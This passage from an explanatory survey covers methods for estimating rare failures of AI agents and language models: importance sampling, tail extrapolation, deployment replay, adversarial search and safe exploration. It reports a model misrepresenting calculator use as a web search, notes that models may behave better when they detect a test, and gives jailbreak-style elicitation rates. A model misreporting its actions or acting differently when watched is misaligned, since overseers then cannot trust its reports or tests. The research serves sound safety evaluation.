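Road safety statistics have this problem too. According to IIHS, about half of all crashes involving human drivers go unreported, as do a third of those with injuries. Waymo therefore raises the human injury rate in its comparison, since unreported crashes would otherwise make human drivers look safer than they are. IIHS also points out that other driverless-car companies report their crashes but not their mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

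In the tests by Rabanser and colleagues, a language model checks each run for broken rules, such as the ban on destructive operations. If it misses a violation, the run counts as clean. Data loss is particularly easy to miss, because a deleted record may cause no trouble until someone looks for it months later.

The company can estimate d by planting failures. Engineers delete records from a copy of the database in ways that the agent might, without disclosing the deletions to the people or programs that check its work. If the checks find 12 of 20 planted deletions, d is about 0.6 and the bound after 1,000 clean jobs is 0.5%. The planted failures should include subtle ones, since a test with only obvious deletions will overstate d. The company should count a job only after enough time has passed for a loss to be discovered.

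### Records that exist because no disaster ended them

If 100 companies each shut down their maintenance agent after its first accident, about 37 agents would still be using the fast procedure after 1,000 jobs. An auditor who examined only those agents would find 37,000 jobs without an accident and calculate an upper bound on the accident rate of about 1 in 12,000, although the true rate is 12 times higher.

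Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that a similar bias affects estimates of human extinction risk. They conclude that, because people can study the past only if no earlier catastrophe prevented their existence, people who rely on historical records systematically underestimate how often such catastrophes happen.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, disagrees with Ćirković and colleagues, using a slightly extended version of their supervolcano example. In each period, a supervolcano erupts with probability p, and life survives an eruption with probability q. If p is 0.5 and q is 0.1, each period has a 0.5 chance of no eruption and a 0.05 chance of an eruption that life survives. In a world where life has survived, eruptions will have occurred in about 0.05/0.55, or 1 in 11, of past periods. The true rate of 0.5 is 5.5 times as high, and Ćirković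 and colleagues use that figure to illustrate the bias.

Thomas accepts the arithmetic but argues that it leaves out what survival itself reveals. With p at 0.5, life would have about a 6-in-a-million chance of lasting 20 periods. With p at 1/11, the chance would be 18%. A surviving observer is therefore much more likely to live where eruptions are rare. The probability of a history with k eruptions in n periods, all of them survivable, is proportional to

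p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k) × q^k

The last factor does not depend on p, so the survivors should estimate p just as they would estimate a coin's chance of landing heads. In a long enough record, the observed rate will be close to the true rate.

The argument depends on a disputed assumption about how people should reason when the number of observers depends on chance, and Thomas expects disagreement on this point. Thomas also imagines a Martian who watches the Earth and would exist whether or not life there survived, so the Martian's existence gives no evidence about the eruption rate. An auditor of AI agents is in much the same position and can largely avoid the dispute.

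How the records were chosen does matter to an auditor. Thomas illustrates this with people who live to 100 on a Mediterranean diet. If a researcher seeks out ten such people, the fact that none died early of a heart attack is no evidence for the diet. If the researcher picks ten young people on the diet at random and all reach 100, that is good evidence for it.

The auditor should therefore start from a list of every agent deployed on a given date, including those that companies later shut down, and check what happened to each. In the example, this would reveal the 63 accidents missing from the survivors' records. Companies should also keep each agent's log on a separate system, because an accident that destroys both the database and the log leaves no record of the failure.

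## Estimating failures too rare to show up in tests

An auditor can collect every agent's record and still find no failure, because none has happened yet. If the fast procedure destroyed data once in 1,000,000 jobs, 30,000 jobs would have a 97% chance of finishing without an accident. To learn about a failure that rare, a company has to get more information from each test.

Repeating the same test many times can greatly change the result. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models on 313 harmful requests that the models should refuse. Each model first gave one answer to each request, always picking the most probable next word. It then gave 10,000 answers to each request, sampled with ordinary randomness. Another language model judged which answers were harmful.

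| Model | Requests with a harmful answer in one try | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The 74% for Llama-3.1-8B is the share of requests that drew at least one answer judged harmful in 10,000 tries, not the share of answers that were harmful. A request with a 1-in-10,000 chance of a harmful answer on each try therefore has a 63% chance of counting. Mistakes by the judge could also inflate the figure, but the result for Olmo-3-7B suggests that they account for at most 18 of the 74 percentage points. Even if every "harmful" answer from Olmo were a false alarm, the judge's false-alarm rate would be only about 1 in 50,000. The inflation could be larger if the judge makes more mistakes on Llama's answers.

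Repeating one request doesn't cover everything either, because chance affects both which jobs arrive and what the agent does with them:

overall failure rate = sum over all possible jobs of (how often the job occurs × chance of failure on that job)

Small differences between jobs can greatly change the chance of failure. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the target models. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Qwen2.5-7B was 1 in 5,000 with the original wording and 45% with the worst rewording.

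### Drawing failures more often than they occur

Importance sampling means drawing rare outcomes more often than they occur, then reweighting them to recover their true probability. Let p(x) be the probability of outcome x in ordinary use, and let h(x) be 1 if x is a failure and 0 if it isn't. The failure rate is

μ = Σ p(x) × h(x)

Now let q(x) be the probability of the same outcome under a different way of sampling, called the proposal. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) changes nothing:

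μ = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × h(x)

The right-hand side is the average of [p(x)/q(x)] × h(x) over outcomes drawn from the proposal. A tester can therefore draw N outcomes from the proposal, give each failure the weight p(x)/q(x), add up the weights and divide by N. This estimate is correct on average if the proposal can produce every failure that ordinary use can produce.

Suppose the maintenance company knows from its logs that 1 job in 1,000 involves an old file format, and suspects that the fast procedure sometimes destroys data on those jobs. On a copy of the database, the engineers run 200 test jobs, half of them with the old format. An old-format job has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and any other job has a weight of 0.999/0.5 = 1.998. If 10 of the 100 old-format jobs destroy data and none of the others do, the estimated failure rate is

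10 × 0.002 / 200 = 0.0001

or 1 in 10,000. The standard error is about 30% of the estimate. The engineers would need more than 100,000 ordinary jobs to match that precision, and 200 ordinary jobs would have a 98% chance of showing no failure at all.

This version requires no access to the agent's internals, because the engineers change only the mix of jobs. Angell and colleagues instead keep the request fixed and change the model. They sample answers from an altered version that gives harmful answers more often, then weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples but took 10 to 20 times fewer. About 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability near 1 in 10,000. The saving was larger for rarer behaviour.

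The comparison can't confirm estimates much below 1 in 10,000. At that probability, 10,000 ordinary samples have a 37% chance of containing no harmful answer, and Angell and colleagues left out requests whose samples contained none. Some of their estimates are far smaller, including one of about 5 in a trillion, which is too small for 10,000 samples to check. Their method also requires the model's weights, the internal numbers set by training, so a company that rents a model through an online service usually can't use it.

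Long tasks are harder still because the weight of a whole answer is the product of the probability ratios at every step, so small mismatches multiply. If the original model's probability exceeds the altered model's by 10% at every step, the weight is about 117 after 50 steps and about 190 million after 200. Angell and colleagues tested single answers, not agents that take hundreds of actions.

Importance sampling can also vary the inputs to a language model. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, describe earlier work by Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton, who estimated how often a random input would make a chosen word fragment the model's most likely next one. The model's response to each input was fixed, so only the inputs were random. Wu and Hilton used importance sampling to concentrate on inputs likely to produce the chosen fragment.

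### When the proposal misses a kind of failure

In the file-format example, suppose the fast procedure also destroys data on 1 in 1,000 ordinary files, for a reason nobody has thought of. The true failure rate is then about 1 in 910. But only 100 of the 200 test jobs involve ordinary files, so the engineers have a 90% chance of seeing none of these failures. If they see none, their estimate stays at about 1 in 10,000, one-eleventh of the true rate. If they see one, its weight of 1.998 raises the estimate to about 1 in 100, nine times the true rate. The estimates are still correct on average, but hardly any of them are close to the true rate.

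Yang and colleagues give a formula that separates the two sources of error:

variance of the estimate = (μ²/N) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r]

Here r is the share of draws that fail, and D measures how much the mix of failures differs between the proposal and ordinary use. If there were only old-format failures, r would be 0.05 and D would be 0, so the bracket would equal 19. The hidden failures hardly change r, but they raise D to about 82 and the bracket to about 1,650. With plain sampling the bracket would be about 910, so the engineers would have done better to test 200 ordinary jobs.

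The test results usually don't reveal the problem. A common check is whether the observed failures have similar weights, since a few huge weights are a sign of an unreliable estimate. In the 90% case, all ten failures have a weight of exactly 0.002, so the estimate passes the check perfectly. Yang and colleagues stress that observed weights can't be used to certify that a proposal covers unobserved failures.

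A proposal that covers too much requires some extra samples, but one that leaves out a type of failure can ruin the estimate. The company should therefore oversample a condition that every data loss must meet, such as the agent issuing a command that can delete or overwrite records, instead of one suspected cause. Most jobs that meet the condition will end well, and the weights correct for oversampling them. Drawing a fixed share of the samples from ordinary use also helps, because it limits the weights. If that share is one tenth, no weight can exceed 10.

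The scoring method can also hide the problem. Under squared relative error, an estimate of zero has an error of 1, while an estimate ten times too high has an error of 81. In one comparison by Yang and colleagues, the estimates for the rarest event were the worst, and most were too low, yet they showed the largest apparent improvement over plain sampling. Yang and colleagues therefore measure error in orders of magnitude and treat an estimate of zero as a complete failure.

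Their own method trains a proposal to produce the event more often, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. They tested it on 319 events with two small models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2. Most events were the appearance of a chosen token (a word or part of one) somewhere in a short passage. These events have no bearing on safety, but their true probabilities can be calculated from the model's next-token probabilities, even when the token almost never appears. For tokens with a probability between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million of appearing in a 50-token passage, the method needed about 1,100 samples for 95% of its estimates to be within a factor of ten of the true probability, compared with about 92 million for plain sampling.

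For less rare events, the compute needed to train the proposal cancels the benefit. The next table shows results, at the same standard of accuracy, for three words appearing in a set order within ten tokens.

| Probability of the event | Plain samples needed | Samples needed after training the proposal | Cost of plain sampling ÷ total cost of the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 386 | 1,156 | 96 | 0.017 |
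| 1 in 9,700 | 28,999 | 256 | 0.42 |
| 1 in 33,000 | 99,215 | 256 | 1.4 |
| 1 in 800,000 | 2,402,465 | 1,152 | 35 |

In this experiment, plain sampling was more efficient for events more common than about 1 in 20,000. When the three words could appear in any order, the proposal had to cover more ways for the event to occur, and the method was still less efficient than plain sampling for an event with a probability of 1 in 12,000. The gains for real failures could be smaller, because Yang and colleagues chose events for which they had a good training signal.

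### Approaching a rare failure in steps

Some failures develop by degrees. An answer that runs to 20,000 tokens has first passed 1,000 and 5,000. A tester can then write a small probability as a product of larger ones:

P(20,000 tokens) = P(1,000) × P(5,000, given 1,000) × P(20,000, given 5,000)

If each factor is 0.1, the product is 1 in 1,000, but the tester never has to estimate a probability below 1 in 10.

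*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea in RareTrap, a method that needs only a model's prompts and answers. RareTrap generates 1,000 prompts from random numbers and keeps the 100 with the longest answers. The length of the shortest of those answers becomes the first threshold. Small random changes to the kept prompts then produce 900 new candidates, and a candidate replaces the prompt it came from only if its answer also passes the threshold. The process repeats until at least a tenth of the answers in the current set reach the target length.

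For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium reasoning effort, the thresholds were 492, 1,022 and 2,243 tokens. About 23% of the final set reached the 6,000-token target, so the estimate was 0.1³ × 0.23, or roughly 1 in 4,300, after 3,700 queries. The same number of ordinary queries would have produced about one such answer on average. The advantage should grow for rarer events, since each further step adds 900 queries and reaches events ten times rarer. But Eshra and colleagues compared their estimates with plain sampling in only four cases and claim no accuracy beyond the range those cases cover.

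The estimates also apply only to the artificial prompts, which RareTrap builds from the vocabulary of a small helper model. Changing the helper changed one estimate from 5% to 0.09%. Eshra and colleagues therefore recommend their rates for comparing models on the same prompts, not for predicting how often a behaviour will occur in use. They tested only overlong and repetitive answers.

Data loss may have no intermediate steps. An agent can delete no records in 999,999 jobs and then a whole database in the next, with no smaller loss first. The number of risky commands per job could serve as a score, but only if jobs with more of them are closer to data loss. Yang and colleagues use data deletion as their example of an event that is easy to define but has no natural measure of progress towards it.

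### Extrapolating from the worst cases seen

A test can also provide evidence about failures too rare to appear in it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) start from each request's elicitation probability, the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. This probability measures how close a request came to producing the behaviour, which can't be seen from a single answer. The requests with the highest probabilities often account for most of the risk, so Jones and colleagues study how the highest probability grows as the number of requests increases.

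They convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p)

which is higher when p is higher. For many kinds of random quantity, the extreme values follow a simple pattern in which

log(share of requests with a score above ψ) ≈ aψ + b

where a and b are constants. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to shares too small for the test to contain.

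Suppose the maintenance company tests 1,000 jobs. The chance of data loss is 1 in 100,000 on the worst job and 1 in 1,000,000 on the tenth worst. The company now has a point for the top 1 in 1,000 jobs and another for the top 1 in 100. The real method uses all ten jobs, but two points are enough to show the arithmetic. In powers of ten, the chance moves from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ as the number of jobs rises tenfold, so the exponent shrinks by a factor of 5/6. A straight line in ψ means that it shrinks by the same factor each time:

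| Number of jobs | Size of the exponent | Chance of data loss on the worst job |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 4.17 | 1 in 15,000 |
| 100,000 | 3.47 | 1 in 3,000 |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across test sizes from 100 to 1,000 requests, 72% were. The misses were often large, since the average error over these forecasts was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50.

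Forecasts extrapolated from the tail underestimated the danger of the worst request 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, underestimated it 72% of the time. Extrapolating from the tail is therefore safer, but an operator should not treat the resulting forecast as an upper limit.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specified answer, which Jones and colleagues could calculate directly from the model. Real failures can take many forms, and estimating their probability by sampling each request hundreds of times takes a lot of computation. In a smaller test that used such sampling, the forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.17 on average. Jones and colleagues suggest importance sampling as a way to get the probabilities with less computation, and Angell and colleagues later used it for a related forecast. They used 30%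 of a set of 7,725 reworded requests to predict how likely the other 70% were to include a request above a given level of risk.

Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary of the research, compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at shallow depths to predict how cold it is further down. A lake can also have a sudden cold layer that shallow measurements wouldn't predict, which suggests how the method can fail. If 1 job in 100,000 involves an old file format that always leads to data loss, there is a 99% chance that 1,000 test jobs include no such file. The ten worst of those jobs then provide no information about the format. Extrapolation works if the worst future cases are more extreme versions of the worst cases in the test. Jones and colleagues accept that a test may be too small to reach the true extremes, and they assume that future requests come from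 the same source as the test requests.

### Replaying past work with a new model

Tests can also miss common failures if the test cases don't resemble real use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a way to test a new model on an older model's past conversations. The company removes the older model's last answer from each conversation and has the new model write a replacement. The share of replacements with a given fault is the forecast rate for the new model. After release, the company measures the real rate in the same way and compares the two.

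The evaluation covered 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour in about 1.3 million conversations with four versions of GPT-5 from August 2025 to March 2026. The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so with a forecast of 15 per 100,000 messages, the real rate would typically be 10 or 22.5. The largest errors were roughly ten times bigger.

OpenAI registered its predictions for GPT-5.4 in advance and made the others after the fact, so the median combines true forecasts with retrospective ones. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the full account of the research, that even the GPT-5.4 forecasts used a method changed after the model's release, although the researchers fixed the forecasts before looking at the results. The worst forecast was for a fault in which the model uses its browser as a calculator but presents this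 as a web search. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 messages, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

For GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that each behaviour's rate would be the same as in the previous model. But it gave the better forecast for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. These are the cases that matter to a company checking whether an update has made its agent worse.

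Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulation and the real system, not from changes in what users asked. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect copy of the real environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This matters for agents because their results depend on files, databases and network services that change all the time. Letting an untested agent act on the real systems could cause the harm the company wants to forecast.

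OpenAI therefore used another language model to simulate the tools when it replayed about 120,000 coding tasks from its own staff. When the simulator had little information, a judge shown one real and one simulated run mistook the simulated run for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator had the original run, a copy of the code from that date, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to some services.

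The maintenance company could replay old jobs in the same way without risking any data. But if nobody knows that the fast procedure corrupts old files, a simulated database may return a realistic success message when the real one would have lost data. Running the commands on a copy of the real database avoids this problem.

Models also have difficulty recognising replayed work as a test, which matters because a model may behave better when it detects one. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, about the same as the 5.4% for real ones, but nearly 100% of the cases in traditional evaluations. Outside auditors, who can't see private conversations, can use public ones, but their estimates are less accurate. Estimates based on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's own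 recent data.

Some failures are still too rare to count, and OpenAI puts the limit at about 1 in 200,000 messages. A disaster that happens once in 10 million conversations has a 90% chance of not appearing in a sample of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could deliberately oversample risky conversations and correct for the oversampling afterwards, which would be a form of importance sampling.

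### Searching for failures on purpose

An adversarial search tries to make the agent fail. A program proposes a job, measures how close the agent came to a disaster, changes the job and tries again. Jonathan Uesato and colleagues proposed this kind of testing for agents in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), which Jones and colleagues cite as early work on rare failures in autonomous driving. People who test language models call the practice red teaming, and often use one language model to write the prompts that test another. Angell and colleagues cite a recent example, *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2026), in which Tim Beyer and colleagues found that such searches are more effective and efficient if they sample several answers to each prompt.

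A successful search proves that a failure is possible and often shows how it happens, which may be all an engineer needs to fix it, but it does not show how often the failure occurs. If a search finds data loss in 50 of 1,000 jobs, that 5% depends on which jobs the search program chose, so it does not estimate how often data loss occurs in the company's work. Jones and colleagues warn that a search can turn up failures too rare to matter in practice. It can also miss common ones by looking in the wrong place or focusing on the first weakness it finds.

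The company can use a search result to estimate a minimum failure rate if it also knows how often the dangerous kind of job occurs. Suppose a search reveals the problem with the old file format, and further tests show that 10% of old-format jobs destroy data. If 1 in 1,000 jobs in the logs has that format, the overall failure rate is at least 1 in 10,000, and other causes could make it higher. A search that finds nothing gives no upper limit on the failure rate, whereas n ordinary trials without a failure support the usual bound of 3/n.

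Forecasts can help testers decide how to search for rare failures. Jones and colleagues considered a tester with a fixed budget who can use either many prompts from a cheaper model or fewer from a better one. Their forecasts were right about which option was more productive 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was more often better. When the two options differed by a factor of more than 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

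### Choosing a method

The choice depends first on how rare a failure must be for the company to accept it. For the fast procedure with L = 2,000, the highest acceptable rate is one data loss in 10,000 jobs, which the company can measure by replaying old jobs. But if it wants to allow for an error by a factor of 21, the largest in OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4, it needs an estimate below 1 in 210,000, which is slightly rarer than OpenAI's method can measure. With L = 2,000,000, the highest acceptable rate is 1 in 10 million, which is far too rare to measure by replay.

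If the engineers can name a condition that every data loss must meet, and know how often that condition occurs, they should oversample it on a copy of the database and reweight the results. Otherwise, an adversarial search is a sensible first step, because it may reveal such a condition. With either method, the company should still run some ordinary jobs to catch causes that nobody suspected. Extrapolation is most useful for judging how the risk grows when an agent moves from 1,000 jobs to 100,000 of the same kind.

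Agreement between methods is reassuring only if they could fail for different reasons. If the engineers build both the importance sampling proposal and the replayed jobs from the same six months of logs, and no file in the old format arrived in that time, both methods can miss that format.

| Method | What it requires | Rarest events in the tests described | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
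| Repeated ordinary sampling | A safe copy of the system and about 3 trials for every 1/μ | About 1 in 10,000 for each request (Angell and colleagues) | Usually gives zero for anything much rarer |
| Importance sampling | The probability of each outcome in ordinary use and under the proposal | About 1 in 10,000 for harmful answers (Angell and colleagues); 1 in a billion for chosen word fragments (Yang and colleagues) | Gives a low estimate if the proposal misses a kind of failure |
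| Rising thresholds | A score that increases before the failure happens | About 1 in 4,300 for a commercial model (Eshra and colleagues) | Rates apply only to the prompts used |
| Extrapolation from the tail | Failure probabilities for each request, and future requests like those tested | The worst of 90,000 requests, forecast from 900 (Jones and colleagues) | Misses new kinds of danger; 34% of forecasts were too low |
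| Replay of past work | Recent records and realistic tools | About 1 in 200,000 messages (OpenAI) | Inaccurate if the tools or the users' requests change |
| Adversarial search | A way to generate and score difficult cases | Gives no rate | Finds cases that never arise in use, or searches in the wrong place |

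## Letting an agent explore without reaching dangerous states

Testers can estimate a failure rate from past records or on a copy of the database. An agent that keeps learning while it works has a harder task, because it has to try new actions without causing the failure it is supposed to avoid. Researchers usually describe this task as a constrained Markov decision process. In a Markov decision process, the current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state and the reward. The constrained version adds a cost, which measures harm separately from reward, and a budget for that cost. The agent looks for the policy with the highest average value of

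Σ γ^t × (reward at step t)

among those that keep the average value of

Σ γ^t × (cost at step t)

at or below the budget B. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so later steps count for less. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, use this form and note that the separation keeps an agent from reaching a high reward through harmful behaviour.

### What a limit on average cost permits

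Suppose the maintenance company leaves data loss out of the reward and instead limits it to an average of one loss per 10,000 jobs. The fast procedure destroys data once every 1,000 jobs on average, ten times the limit, so the agent can use it for one job in ten. The agent then earns an average reward of 1.02 per job instead of 1.0, and still destroys data once every 10,000 jobs on average, which the limit allows.

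An average also hides how the harm is spread. A procedure that loses 2 units on every job has the same average loss as one that loses nothing on 999 jobs and 2,000 units on the next. Discounting can hide a late disaster almost completely. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a data loss at step 500 counts less than 1% as much against the budget as the same loss at the start.

Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026) argue in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* that most guarantees are inadequate when a single violation can do damage, because they either hold only after learning has finished or rule out violations only on average. They give every state a safety value and require that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent stay at or above a threshold at every step of the run. Their first experiment uses a δ of 0.05, which means that if 20 agents explored under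 such a guarantee, on average at most one would ever enter an unsafe state.

### Growing a set of safe states

Matteo Turchetta, Felix Berkenkamp and Andreas Krause developed an early method for exploring without reaching dangerous states in *Safe exploration in finite Markov decision processes with Gaussian processes* (2016). The agent starts in states known to be safe, takes measurements there, and adds nearby states to the safe set once the measurements imply they are safe too. An earlier method, SafeOpt, did the same for bandit problems, in which the agent can jump directly to any option it has certified as safe. A robot has to travel between states, so the 2016 method also requires a safe route to each new state and back.

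The agent can certify a state it has never visited because it assumes a slope limit, the most that the safety value can change over a given distance. A new state counts as safe if

lower bound at a known safe state − slope limit × distance ≥ threshold

Suppose a rover measures how firm the ground is and will sink if the firmness is below 0.5. Where it stands, its measurements put the firmness at at least 0.8, and firmness changes by at most 2 per metre. The rule becomes 0.8 − 2 × distance ≥ 0.5, so the rover may extend its safe set by 0.15 metres. If the lower bound at the new position is 0.6, the next extension is only 0.05 metres. The steps get shorter as the ground gets softer, and the rover stops before it sinks.

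The slope limit has to come from someone who understands the terrain. The table shows what happens if firmness starts at exactly 0.8 and falls by 2 per metre but the engineers assume a different limit.

| Assumed slope limit | Distance the rover may go | Actual firmness there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per metre | 0.30 m | 0.20, so the rover sinks |
| 2 per metre | 0.15 m | 0.50 |
| 4 per metre | 0.075 m | 0.65 |

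A limit that is too high is safe but can stop exploration. On a map with cells 0.2 metres wide, an extension of 0.15 metres reaches no new cell, so the rover must stay where it is until further measurements raise its lower bound to 0.9.

The 2016 method gets its lower bounds from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate and a margin of error for every state. The computation grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so twice as many measurements take eight times as long. Murali and colleagues replace the Gaussian process with an average of nearby measurements. Their algorithm, CoLSafe-MDP, keeps running totals for each state, and a new measurement changes only the totals close to it. An update therefore takes the same time after 10,000 measurements as after ten. The margin of error around the average is

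slope limit × pooling radius + a noise term that shrinks as measurements accumulate

where the pooling radius is the distance within which the algorithm combines measurements. The first part never shrinks. If the rover pools measurements within 0.1 metres and the slope limit is 2, the margin always exceeds 0.2. An average firmness of 0.65 then gives a lower bound below 0.45, and the rover can't extend its safe set from that spot however often it measures.

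Murali and colleagues tested CoLSafe-MDP on a map of real Martian terrain, where a simulated rover had to avoid slopes steeper than 29 degrees, which covered about a sixth of the map. The algorithm finished exploring in 0.79 seconds without entering an unsafe cell. An older method based on Gaussian processes took 10.73 seconds and entered one unsafe cell, although it also has a proof of safety. Such proofs hold only with high probability, and only if the method's settings suit the terrain.

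The paper also reports 1,979 certified states for CoLSafe-MDP and 674 for the older method. The first figure is hard to interpret, because a 40-by-40 map has only 1,600 cells. CoLSafe-MDP saves computing time, but Murali and colleagues acknowledge that it expands its safe set more cautiously and needs more exploration steps.

The guarantee requires a safe starting set, a correct slope limit, well-behaved measurement noise, and exact knowledge of where each action leads. The slope limit matters most because it is the agent's only basis for entering a state it has never tried.

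Suppose a certified patch of ground gives way at random, on average once in 1,000 visits. The method can't represent this risk, because it treats the safety of a state as a fixed number. The rover measures a firmness of 0.8 on every visit until the ground collapses. Visits without a collapse can raise the lower bound on safety, but the algorithm never lowers it, because it keeps the tightest bounds it has found.

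The engineers could try to include random failures by defining the safety value as the chance of a clean visit. For the fast procedure with L = 2,000, that chance must be at least 9,999 in 10,000. With the margin of error from Murali and colleagues, 400 states and δ = 0.05, the agent would need roughly a billion visits to a single state, all of them clean, to certify that state from its own record. Under the rule of three, it would need 30,000 clean visits for one state. The difference arises mainly because, over n visits, their margin shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, while the rule of three's bound shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

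A more basic difficulty for the maintenance agent is that its actions have no natural distance between them. A command that deletes one record can differ by a few characters from one that deletes the whole table, so there is no basis for assuming a slope limit.

### Falling back on a trusted policy

Wendl and colleagues' method, SOOPER, needs only one trusted policy, not a map of safe states. For the maintenance agent, this could be the slow procedure. In their experiments, they use a simulator or past records to train a cautious policy. It has to stay within the budget under every model of the environment that is plausible given the existing evidence.

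On the real system, the agent follows a new policy but checks each action before taking it. The action goes ahead if

cost so far + γ^t × predicted further cost < B

and otherwise the trusted policy takes over. The prediction covers the cost of taking the proposed action and following the trusted policy from then on, plus a penalty for every step at which the agent's model of the environment is uncertain.

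Suppose the budget for a run is 10, the agent has used 6, and discounting is negligible. If a manoeuvre is predicted to use 3 more, the total is 9 and the agent goes ahead. If it is predicted to use 5 more, the total is 11 and the trusted policy acts instead. Part of that 5 may be the penalty for uncertainty, so the prediction may fall to 3.5 once the agent has more data about similar situations. The rule then permits the manoeuvre it blocked before. The range of permitted behaviour grows this way without anybody specifying which manoeuvres to add.

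The agent trains its new policy in simulated runs on its learned model. A simulated run ends wherever the trusted policy would have taken over, and the agent then receives a cautious estimate of the reward the trusted policy would have collected from that point. This gives the agent an incentive to find routes that collect more reward without triggering the switch. It also gets a bonus for visiting situations where its model is uncertain. Earlier methods usually enlarged the safe set in a separate phase before attempting the task, and could perform very badly during that phase. SOOPER does both at once, and Wendl and colleagues prove that its average regret per episode shrinks towards zero.

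There is also a proof that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. The proof assumes that random disturbances follow a normal distribution, that the effects of small changes in state or action stay within a known limit, that the environment is regular enough to predict from limited data, and that the trusted policy is safe. The last assumption matters most, because the agent relies on that policy whenever it knows too little to rely on anything else.

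In five simulated tasks, Wendl and colleagues trained the trusted policies under altered physics, then let the agents learn under the true physics. SOOPER always stayed within the budget in all five. They also ran it on a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres while making 60 control decisions a second. Over five repetitions, the car learned to earn about twice the reward of its trusted policy and kept to the safety limit during training. The proof does not fully cover the neural networks used in these experiments, so the race car result is useful evidence beyond the proof.

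However, this evidence is about average cost. In most experiments, Wendl and colleagues estimate a policy's cost from 128 runs. If one run in 1,000 ended in disaster, there would be an 88% chance of seeing no disasters in 128 runs.

The switching rule would not reliably protect the maintenance agent from its 1-in-1,000 data loss either. A budget for average cost may permit the loss outright, and a stricter budget helps only if the agent's prediction includes the danger. In practice, SOOPER measures uncertainty by how much the predictions of several neural networks differ. After 500 clean fast jobs, networks trained on those jobs will probably all predict zero cost for the fast procedure. The penalty for uncertainty then shrinks and the agent goes ahead, although 500 clean jobs are weak evidence against a 1-in-1,000 flaw. The agent would switch to the slow procedure only after the first accident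 had destroyed the data and exhausted the budget.

The fallback is much more useful against dangers the agent can predict. If its model links old file formats to data loss, it can use the slow procedure for those files, or pause and ask a person. Wendl and colleagues don't cover limits on the probability of reaching particular states, which they leave to future work. A company would want that kind of limit for data loss because it restricts how often the loss happens rather than its average cost.

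### Recovery controllers and learned warnings

Other methods let the agent get into difficulty and then rescue it, so they need a way to tell when to intervene. In 2021, Brijen Thananjeyan and colleagues trained a safety critic to estimate the risk that an action will break a safety constraint. A recovery policy took control whenever the estimate crossed a threshold (recounted in Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, *SafeExplorer*, 2026). In the same year, in *Conservative safety critics for exploration*, Homanga Bharadhwaj and colleagues trained the critic to overestimate danger when the risk was uncertain.

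A critic of either kind has to learn what comes before a failure, but a record without failures contains no examples. Deliberately overestimating the risk helps with actions the agent has hardly tried, but it helps less with the fast procedure after 500 clean jobs, because by then the action looks familiar and harmless.

SafeExplorer uses a boundary set by the designer instead of a learned warning. Daneshmand and colleagues study simulated walking robots, where failure means falling. The safe region includes all states within a certain distance of the normal upright pose. The learning agent controls the robot inside this region. When the robot leaves it, a separate recovery controller takes over and brings the robot back towards that pose. The region starts small and grows during training. Because the designer sets the boundary well before the point where a robot would fall, interventions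 are frequent and mostly harmless.

SafeExplorer builds on a standard method, PPO (proximal policy optimization), which makes an action more likely if it led to a high reward. Rescues complicate this because an ordinary update treats the recovery controller's actions as the agent's own. Importance sampling can't correct this when the controller always does the same thing in the same state, because its choice then has no probability density to divide by. SafeExplorer counts the reward from the whole run but adjusts only the probabilities of actions the agent chose inside the safe region. Daneshmand and colleagues prove that this gives the correct average update for the agent and the controller working together. SafeExplorer also teaches the agent to copy the controller's actions, but only from successful rescues.

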